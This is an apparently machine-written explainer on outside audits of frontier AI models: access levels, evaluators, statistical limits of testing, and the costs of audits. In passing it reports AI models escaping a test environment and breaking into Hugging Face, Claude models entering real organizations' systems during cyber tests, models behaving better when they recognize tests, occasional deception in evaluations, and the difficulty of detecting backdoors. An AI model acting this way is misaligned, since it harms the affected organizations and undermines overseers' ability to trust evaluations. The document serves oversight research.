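# Outside Scrutiny of AI Models: Access for Auditors and Protection for Independent Researchers

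## Who examines AI models from outside, and how

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models and test them before release. Outside testers include nonprofits and consulting firms working under contract, government agencies, university researchers, journalists, and hobbyists with ordinary accounts. Some examine only a model, for example to see whether it can help someone write malicious software. Others examine the company behind it, for example to see whether it keeps its published safety promises.

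A developer is a company that trains an AI model and controls access to it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts models that are no more than one year behind the best. The developer of a frontier model largely decides who else may examine it and how closely. Most outsiders get little access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

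### What a developer holds

The most closely guarded item is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to input. Someone who has the weights can run the model without anyone's permission, inspect its internal calculations, or train it further. Some companies publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight". The makers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers, and users send text in and get text back.

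Developers also keep checkpoints, copies of the weights from various points in training, which would let a tester see when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared. They have the training data and records of what they filtered out. A tester who knows that the company removed papers on dangerous viruses, or tried to and missed some, has a much better idea of what to test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists other non-public material that a developer could share: full reports of its internal tests, transcripts of staff trying to make the model misbehave ("red-teaming"), and measurements of how often its safeguards fail.

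Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Three organizations were involved, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering the incidents without the logs of those runs.

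Some models are never released outside the company that built them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI built only for internal use. The model was mainly responsible for a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No member of the public could have tested it beforehand.

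### What the public product lets anyone test

A person with an ordinary account reaches the model through several layers of controls. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests. A system prompt, which the user usually doesn't see, gives it standing instructions. Separate filters, called classifiers, may block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. If a tester asks how to culture a dangerous virus and gets nothing useful, the model may not know the answer, may have learned to refuse, may be following the system prompt, or may never have received the question. The tester may be unable to tell which of these happened.

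Safeguards on the released product can therefore hide what a model is able to do, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They add that rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send, can leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result. A tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing, even once, a behavior that appears in one answer in 10,000.

Companies' terms further limit what outside researchers may do. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to reverse-engineer its models, extract output automatically, get around rate limits or bypass safety measures, and its services agreement places similar bans on business customers. Anthropic requires consumers to follow its usage policy and bars them from using its services to develop competing products. The usage policy allows security research on systems that the researcher owns, with the system owner's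 authorization, or within an authorized bug bounty or disclosure program (through which a company invites outsiders to report flaws). Claude runs on Anthropic's systems, so attacking it without authorization seems to fall outside these exceptions.

The usual way to find out whether a model's safeguards work is to try to get past them. But a researcher who does this on a normal OpenAI account breaks the contract, whatever the motive.

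### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, sometimes interchangeably, but Brundage and colleagues define each one. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organization that operates it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organization's activities, records, technology and claims, to give assurance that the organization's statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

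Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with making a chemical weapon. An outside tester writes and sends 1,000 such requests, and the model refuses 940. This test is an evaluation, and it would have been worth doing even if the developer had claimed nothing. The result doesn't yet show that the claim is false. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, since the margin of error on 1,000 requests is about 1.5 percentage points either way, but the tester's requests may have been harder than the developer's.

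To verify the 99% figure, a tester needs to know which version of the model the staff tested, whether the filters were on, which requests they sent, and who decided what counted as a refusal. The tester can then repeat the measurement and see whether the result is the same.

Even if the 99% figure is accurate, an auditor would still need to find out whether it is good enough under the company's own safety policy, whether staff ran the test before or after the release, who had the authority to stop the release, and what the company does about the 1% that gets through. Querying the model can't answer these questions, so the auditor needs records and interviews, and then states whether the company meets a given standard.

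Six companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under the definitions above, these are quite different jobs, and a company could keep the pledge by working with either.

### Who does the examining

Developers' own teams have the deepest access. OpenAI's staff run hacking tests such as ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that each require the model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Anthropic's staff have run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, starting with 40 challenges and adding harder ones as the models improved.

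An evaluator is an outside person or organization that tests or examines a model or a developer under an agreement with it. The nonprofit METR measures how well AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) handle long tasks. Another nonprofit, SecureBio, tests what models can do in biology. The company Irregular builds simulated computer networks for models to attack, and Claude reached the open internet from one of its test environments. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in mid-September 2026 that people from the consulting firm Accenture would examine the company with access much like an employee's. Someone who works inside a developer on such terms is called an embedded evaluator.

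An auditor is an evaluator who checks a developer's claims or practices against evidence and a standard, and reports a conclusion. Much of what contracted bodies do today is testing that doesn't meet this definition. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, aims to make auditing a routine practice with its own standards.

Governments have set up their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues write that the two have found safety problems that developers then fixed. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department, and concentrates on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs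 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which avoids the problem of the unanswered virus question described above.

An independent researcher studies a model without a contract with its developer, usually through the public product. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, does much of its published work on models that anyone can pay to use. University researchers are also independent when they have no agreement with the developer. Anka Reuel at Stanford studies how well evaluations work, and Shayne Longpre at MIT is designing a system that lets anyone report a flaw they find in a model. A university group that signs an access agreement for one project counts as an evaluator until the project ends.

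Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, numbers the groups by their distance from the company. The developer's own staff are the first party, invited testers such as the UK institute are the second, and users, journalists, academics and well-meaning hackers are the third. He estimated that AI systems had reached about a billion people in tens of languages. In-house testers probably don't speak all of those languages, so the third group can find things the others would miss. Not everyone uses "third party" this way. Brundage and colleagues use it for outside assessors in general, and Anthropic uses it for Irregular, a partner it works with closely, so a "third-party evaluation" in a company's announcement may well be one that the company arranged.

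### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

These terms describe how much of the model an examiner can see. The invented weapons claim can serve as the test case for each.

With black-box access, the examiner sees only inputs and outputs. This is enough to send the 1,000 requests, count refusals, and then repeat the requests reworded, translated, or presented as fiction. A black-box examiner under contract can still do far more than a member of the public. Charnock and colleagues' definition of black-box access includes questioning a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse requests, and switching off the filters. The examiner can then test what information the model can provide, separately from what it would normally refuse to provide. Coverage is limited because nobody can try every possible input. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding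 backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger.

With grey-box access, the examiner also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. In the weapons case, the examiner could read off the chance that a reply begins with "Sure" instead of an apology. If that chance is 1 in 5,000, a black-box run of 1,000 requests would produce no such reply about four times in five. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access, meaning that the examiner can train the model further on chosen examples. A few hundred examples of compliance may be enough to show how easily the refusals can be removed.

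White-box access lets an examiner see and modify all of a model's internals. The examiner can find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, suppress it while the model runs, and send the 1,000 requests again. If the model then gives working instructions, it already had the knowledge and had only learned to refuse. Charnock and colleagues write that such interventions can expose dangerous abilities that tests on inputs and outputs miss. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of leaking the developer's secrets.

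Other writers define these access levels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for someone who has the logs and prompts of a working system but not the model's internals or training data. A business that builds its product on another company's model is usually in this position. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" without listing what it includes is therefore ambiguous.

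### From the 2024 agreements to the pledges of autumn 2026

- August 29, 2024: The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release, as set out in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
- May 5, 2026: CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
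- June 2, 2026: President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government vetting before release, Newsday (2026) reported.
- July 2026: OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.
- July 30, 2026: Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests, the earliest in April.
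- August 26, 2026: OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day.
- September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).
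- December 3, 2026: The six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

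## The case for outside access and the objections to it

Proponents of deeper outside access to models usually argue that developers gain from favorable test results, and that their testing teams share assumptions and so tend to miss the same things. They add that much of the evidence about safety has to stay confidential, so developers can't settle doubts simply by publishing more. They therefore want independent experts to see the confidential evidence and report their conclusions.

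Brundage and colleagues make this argument in detail. AVERI, where Brundage works, exists to promote auditing, so it has a stake in the conclusion. Each premise is true to some extent, but the conclusion also requires that outside experts can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, that they are free to say so, and that their work is worth its cost. Most of the serious objections are about these conditions.

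### Developers gain from favorable results

A developer can mislead people with accurate numbers by running many tests and publishing only the best result. A clear example involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score that adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents.

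*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena at once, under disguised names, and then published the score of only one. Meta had 27 versions there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none.

Choosing the best of several versions' scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. To show this on the real site, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high.

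Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its rules on such tests had been public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and employs several of the paper's authors. The two copies' margins of error overlapped. By Arena's own analysis, 50 private tests add about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks toward zero as new users vote. Arena also rejected a claimed gain of about 100 points because it came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Singh and colleagues report that simulation's results inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

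Arena is probably right that luck adds little to a score once enough new votes arrive. But the programmer Simon Willison objected that its first response didn't address what he considered the most interesting problem, that companies can withdraw their low scores without anyone seeing them. Arena has since promised that if a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in. It still publishes results only for models the public can use.

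Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had barely been involved in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be secondhand.

Singh and colleagues found the 27 versions from outside, by collecting data from the site. They couldn't see how each version had scored, so they couldn't work out how much Meta had gained by choosing among them. Someone with Meta's test records could have looked it up.

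This case is about popularity, not safety. But a company testing whether its model can help make a weapon would prefer a low score, and the lowest of several scores is biased downward in the same way. Without a record of every run, an outsider cannot know whether a company has reported only its lowest score.

### In-house teams miss things

Longpre argues that no company can hire testers for everything people do with a general-purpose model. Children use these systems for companionship, and criminals use them to attack software. Outside testers include doctors, lawyers and journalists, who may recognize a bad answer that an engineer would miss. Some tricks for getting past safeguards work on several companies' models, but a company's own testers mostly see only that company's models. Longpre praises the companies' in-house teams and wants outside testing in addition to their work.

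This is a good reason to let many people test the public product, but a weak one for showing a few auditors the weights or internal records. Brundage and colleagues justify that deeper access by citing groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to suppress their own doubts. They add that an auditor who works with several companies can compare them and pass on good practices.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Each was scored from 0 to 3 for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of the gap seems to come from the method, since the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic.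 An outside study that ignored privacy would not turn up in the search for that topic, while a developer's report that ignored it scored zero. The grades also measure only detail, so a flawed evaluation could still score highly.

The interviews suggest that companies sometimes stay quiet about topics they know about, so blind spots are only part of the problem. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. One employee of a commercial developer told the researchers that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies report nothing on the environment because they don't want to look bad.

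Outsiders leave gaps too. They mostly study popular American models, followed by Chinese ones. They have published almost nothing on the treatment of data workers, because only the developers have the facts. Only 8% of developers' reports mention the subject.

### Some evidence has to stay confidential

Developers withhold detailed accounts of their safeguards, because these would help people get around them, and analyses of how someone might use a model to build a biological weapon. Yet without such details, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a reader often can't tell under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or left out a bad result. Other industries deal with this by showing confidential evidence, under strict terms, to a few people such as financial auditors, potential buyers of a company, and hackers hired to test its security.

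But companies also withhold information that would be harmless to publish. Nobody could attack a model using its energy consumption or the wages of the people who labeled its training data. One employee interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, or are legally required. Requiring companies to publish facts like energy use and wages would be simpler and cheaper than an audit, although someone may still need to check the figures. The case for confidential access is much stronger for safeguards, tests of dangerous abilities, security, and models that the company uses only internally.

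### What the industry accepts

The major developers accept part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors and when they consider doing so worthwhile. It gives outside assessment three functions. The invented developer from the previous section, whose model supposedly refuses 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons, helps illustrate them.

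- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor might send the same requests again, examine whether they resemble what a real attacker would ask, or review the reasoning that leads from the 99% figure to the decision to release.
- Robustness means testing the same claim by other methods. The assessor writes new requests, or tries to trick the model into answering.
- Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A chemist might design the test questions for the company's team to use.

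The Forum thinks some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold (a level of ability at which the company's safety policy requires extra safeguards). Models near or past a threshold may also need robustness tests. The Forum sees particular value in outside help when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is so specialized or classified that the developer lacks the expertise or data.

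The Forum also describes the limits of outside assessment. Repeating a test requires nearly the same version of the model and complete notes on the original procedure, which are often hard to get. Even then, models don't answer the same way every time. Documents may describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it does. Few people know both a dangerous subject and how to test models on it. Without technical standards, one assessor's results are hard to compare with another's.

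The Forum's support is weaker than it looks. A chemist who designs questions for a company's private use isn't checking the company, but the company could still announce that it had worked with third-party assessors. The Forum also allows the developer's own employees to run "open-ended" robustness tests, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. And it leaves the timing and depth to the developer, so a developer that wrongly believes its model is far from a threshold will choose the lightest check, even though someone else should be checking that belief.

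### What it costs to let outsiders in

Outside access could expose trade secrets. Auditors may learn how a company trains its models or when it plans to release the next one, and they will still know this valuable information after they return the documents. The risk to the company is greater because the same auditors would work for several developers, which Brundage and colleagues count as an advantage. Confidentiality agreements help, and accounting firms handle the same problem when they audit competitors. Auditors also often don't need to see trade secrets. For example, they can use dated records and interviews to find out whether staff ran a safety test before a release, without seeing any training code.

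**Security.** In April 2026 a group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, without authorization. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor and that the group had guessed the model's location with the help of previously leaked information. The contractor wasn't an auditor, but auditors would add to the number of outsiders with some kind of access.

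*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses the risks of having an outside party check whether a company follows its own safety policy. It cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The researchers suggest that developers vet reviewers, log every file the reviewers open, and keep sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviewers may also find security holes, and the researchers think this benefit could outweigh the added risk. That seems plausible for a reviewer reading test logs in a supervised room, but it is less clear for one working directly with the weights, since a company can't undo the theft of its weights. Controlled sites and interfaces can reduce this risk, but they cost money and are less convenient.

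Outside reviews require fees and staff time. Managers have to negotiate the terms, lawyers have to review what the company hands over, and engineers have to sit through interviews. Some of these costs are the same for companies of any size, so they burden small developers more. Homewood and colleagues recommend appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and doing an internal review first, so that the company doesn't pay outsiders to find problems its own staff could have found. A careful company will still spend money that a careless competitor saves, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want most of the industry to take part.

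**Delay.** Outside testing currently delays releases very little, mainly because evaluators accept so little time. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and ended up with four, after reducing the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a standard several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Meeting that standard would have taken another 16 business days, more than three weeks, which is a long time when competitors are about to release their own models.

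But some of the work doesn't have to wait for the finished model. The Forum itself says that reviews of test design are most useful early on, and Homewood and colleagues suggest checking compliance with the safety policy every 12 months, whatever the release schedule. Only tests of the final model and its safeguards have to happen between the end of training and the release. For a model with dangerous abilities, a delay of a few weeks seems reasonable.

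### Whether the findings mean anything

Testing may not be good enough to justify outside access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Models may also behave better when they notice a test, and OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they think nobody is watching.

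These problems affect the developer's own tests just as much, so they don't justify trusting the company instead. They are a good reason to be skeptical about paying for another set of test questions. Records and interviews are less vulnerable, because a model's behavior during testing doesn't change facts such as the date staff finished testing it. Some test results are still informative. For example, Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing so in pursuit of a long-term goal.

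A shallow audit could leave people worse off than no audit, because they would stop worrying. Auditors may be lenient because they want to keep their clients. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors before they collapsed in accounting scandals. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, or because admitting that they knew about a risk could hurt the company in court. The policy under review may also be too vague to violate. Homewood and colleagues point to OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in which the company described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". And a compliance review won't reveal that a policy is inadequate, because it only checks whether the company follows it.

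Several measures can partly reduce the risk that an audit gives false reassurance. Reviewers can list the commitments that were too vague to check, and they can interview staff privately, since employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer things they haven't told their own managers. A company can also choose a reviewer who sells it nothing else. But these measures work only if done properly, and the public usually sees only that an audit took place. The risk of false reassurance is probably the best reason to refuse an audit with poor access rather than accept it as a first step.

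### Whether governments should do it

Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and they can handle classified information. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which draws on nine auditing regimes, recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security more efficiently, under public oversight.

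Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing, including the deep examinations, to private auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with new kinds of models. They also think that giving audits to governments, which will already regulate AI, enforce the rules and set national security policy, would concentrate too much power over AI oversight in one place. They still want public authorities to set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

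So neither proposal leaves everything to the state or market, and they mainly disagree about who should do the most sensitive tests. Governments have the better claim where the test itself involves secrets, such as the design of nuclear weapons. Checking a company's records year after year is a much larger job, and it's hard to see why the examiners would have to be civil servants, as long as the company can't control them.

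### When an outside examination is worth its cost

Five questions can help someone decide:

1. What decision could the result change? If the company will release the model whatever the examiner finds, and no customer or regulator will act on the report either, the money is better spent elsewhere.
2. How much harm would follow if the developer's claim were wrong? A model near a dangerous threshold, or a safeguard that nobody has used before, justifies much more work than a claim about how well a model summarizes emails.
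3. Could the developer just publish the evidence? If that would be safe, ask for it first.
4. If the claim were false, would the examiner have enough access and time to notice?
5. Can the examiner report an unwelcome answer?

The release depends on the chemical weapons claim, an error in it could help someone hurt people, and publishing the full set of requests with the model's answers would show attackers which requests get through. An examiner who gets a week with the public product can find some requests that the model should have refused, but can't check how the company arrived at 99%, so that examination fails the fourth question. An examination would be worth paying for if the examiner had the original requests, the scoring rules, the logs of every run and the freedom to publish a lower figure.

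## Deciding how much access an audit needs

An access request should start from the ways a claim could be false. The hypothetical 99% refusal rate for chemical weapons requests could be misleading in at least four ways, and an examiner needs different access to detect each one.

| How the 99% figure could mislead | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's requests were easier than a real attacker's | The original requests, and enough queries to send harder ones |
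| Staff ran several tests and reported the best | Logs of every run |
| The filters did most of the refusing, and some customers get the model without them | A switch for the filters, and a list of the versions in use |
| The model refused because it recognized a test | Its written reasoning, and perhaps its internal activity |

Only the last row might require white-box access. An examiner with only the weights would not learn how many test runs the staff had discarded.

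### What the examiner receives

Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access, information and time, and combine them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They created the levels partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Each level includes all the access in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
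| Model access | Queries to the model, to earlier checkpoints and to a helpful-only version; written reasoning; a switch for the filters | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks each word; word probabilities; the filters' verdicts | Reading and changing internal activity; fine-tuning toward any goal the evaluator defines; the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt; tools the model can use; topics kept in or left out of the training data; statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed methods behind internal tests; settings used in the product | Full internal test reports and transcripts; breakdown of the training data; the filters' thresholds |
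| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A step change in ability, where the release depends on the result |

Outside testers often get less than AL1 access because they have too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* dates the UK institute's access to September 22 and says that both groups wrote up their first findings "on fairly short notice".

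A few days were enough to find that the model sometimes remarked on being tested, but probably not to determine whether recognizing tests changed its behavior. The UK institute reported such remarks in 16.6% of its scenarios, against 3.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo found no strategic deception in tasks where other models deceived up to 12% of the time, but couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognized the tests. To find out, Apollo would have had to rerun the tests with that recognition suppressed, or build more realistic ones.

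An agreement should state the number of days as well as the access level. Charnock and colleagues give AL1 evaluators at least 20 business days in one place, but write elsewhere that these evaluators lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones.

The three parts also affect each other. Extra documents don't help an evaluator much if there is no time to read them. A developer that worries about leaking documents could offer deeper model access instead. A developer that can't give the evaluator much time could provide word probabilities, which let an evaluator reach a firm estimate from fewer answers. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one part can fully replace another. For example, backdoors are very hard to find from inputs and outputs alone, even for someone who has read the whole training dataset.

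They consider AL2 clearly achievable for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so AL3 was still experimental.

### How much confidence the result supports

The AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are a separate scale with a similar name. They describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what the evaluator was given.

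| Level | Typical length and access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
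| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; faulty hardware from suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

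Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if companies invested.

In the weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor could write that three weeks of testing found nothing to contradict the 99% figure. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that a sample of the developer's tests gave the same results when repeated, that customers get the same model that staff tested, and that managers followed the release rules. An AAL-3 auditor could say whether the company is also running a version that doesn't refuse.

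Deep access to one model doesn't put an audit high on the AAL scale. An evaluator who had AL3 access to a single model for six weeks, but saw no incident records and interviewed no staff, would still fall short of AAL-2. The two scales don't match at their lowest levels either. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1 describes a three-week evaluation, shorter than the 20 business days of AL1. Their AAL-1 also includes the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3.

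Brundage and colleagues tie assurance to the whole company because an audit can be right about what it examined and still give the wrong impression. The auditors may have seen the best-behaved of many models, or the company may change a filter the week after the audit. Safe parts may combine into an unsafe product, for example when a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in a chat window is given tools and a long task. A company that protects its public service well may also protect its stored weights badly. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products in mid-2026 would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. So an auditor should ask for a list of all models and versions before asking for deep access to any of them.

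### How many tests the question needs

Suppose an examiner sends n weapons requests and the model never gives usable instructions. The model might still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a lucky streak would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

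The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the 3/n version for samples of more than 30 and includes a warning that observing no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If the model received a million such requests in a year, up to 3,000 could still succeed.

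Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts through invented scenarios that tempt a model to deceive people for its own benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in the half of the runs where it could reason at length first, about 26,000 in all, so the upper limit on its deception rate there is roughly 1 in 8,700. It deceived twice in the other half, which changes the 3 in the formula to 6.3 and raises the limit to about 1 in 4,100. The real limits are probably higher, because the prompts came from a hand-built set of scenarios and many were likely close variants of each other.

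Limits on queries now directly limit what an examiner can claim. The query caps below are invented, but SecureBio did have four days with OpenAI's Astra, and the minimum at AL1 is 20 business days.

| Requests allowed per day | Upper limit after 4 clean days | Upper limit after 20 clean days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,333 | 1 in 6,667 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 13,333 | 1 in 66,667 |

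Someone also has to read the answers. At two minutes each, 20,000 answers take 667 hours, which is more than four people can do in 20 working days. An automatic grader would be faster, but the examiner would have to measure how often it is wrong.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates when a clean result is useful. If 299 answers are all harmless, an auditor can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more at the 95% level. For a harm that common, 520 clean answers are stronger evidence of safety than one harmful answer would be of danger. For rarer harms, Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum and compares a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers don't double the odds in favor of the safer model. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should look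 for other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

Skilled attackers can test a model better than a fixed list of prompts can. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers from a fixed list on which a dangerous model fails once per 1,000 prompts. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why giving experts time to adapt may be more useful than raising the query limit.

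All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what real attackers would send. An examiner who tries a thousand rewordings of one request learns little about how the model would respond to a different request.

### Trading access against data

A developer that refuses to show a model's internals might offer more queries instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, propose a way to measure whether that is a fair exchange. It has seven steps:

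1. Choose the audit task and what to measure, such as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance, such as the average error in the estimated gap.
3. Design a probe, which here means a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and returns an estimate. Train it on cases where the right answer is known and test it on others.
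4. List the auditor's resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test a probe with every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines connecting the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map.

If the same line passes through a point with much access and little data and a point with little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If the lines run parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't help.

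Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next added its raw score or word probabilities. Further levels added the hidden layers, which process the input in successive steps before the output layer, starting with the one nearest the output. They applied the method to three tasks.

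| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How far apart are average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
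| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Score | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

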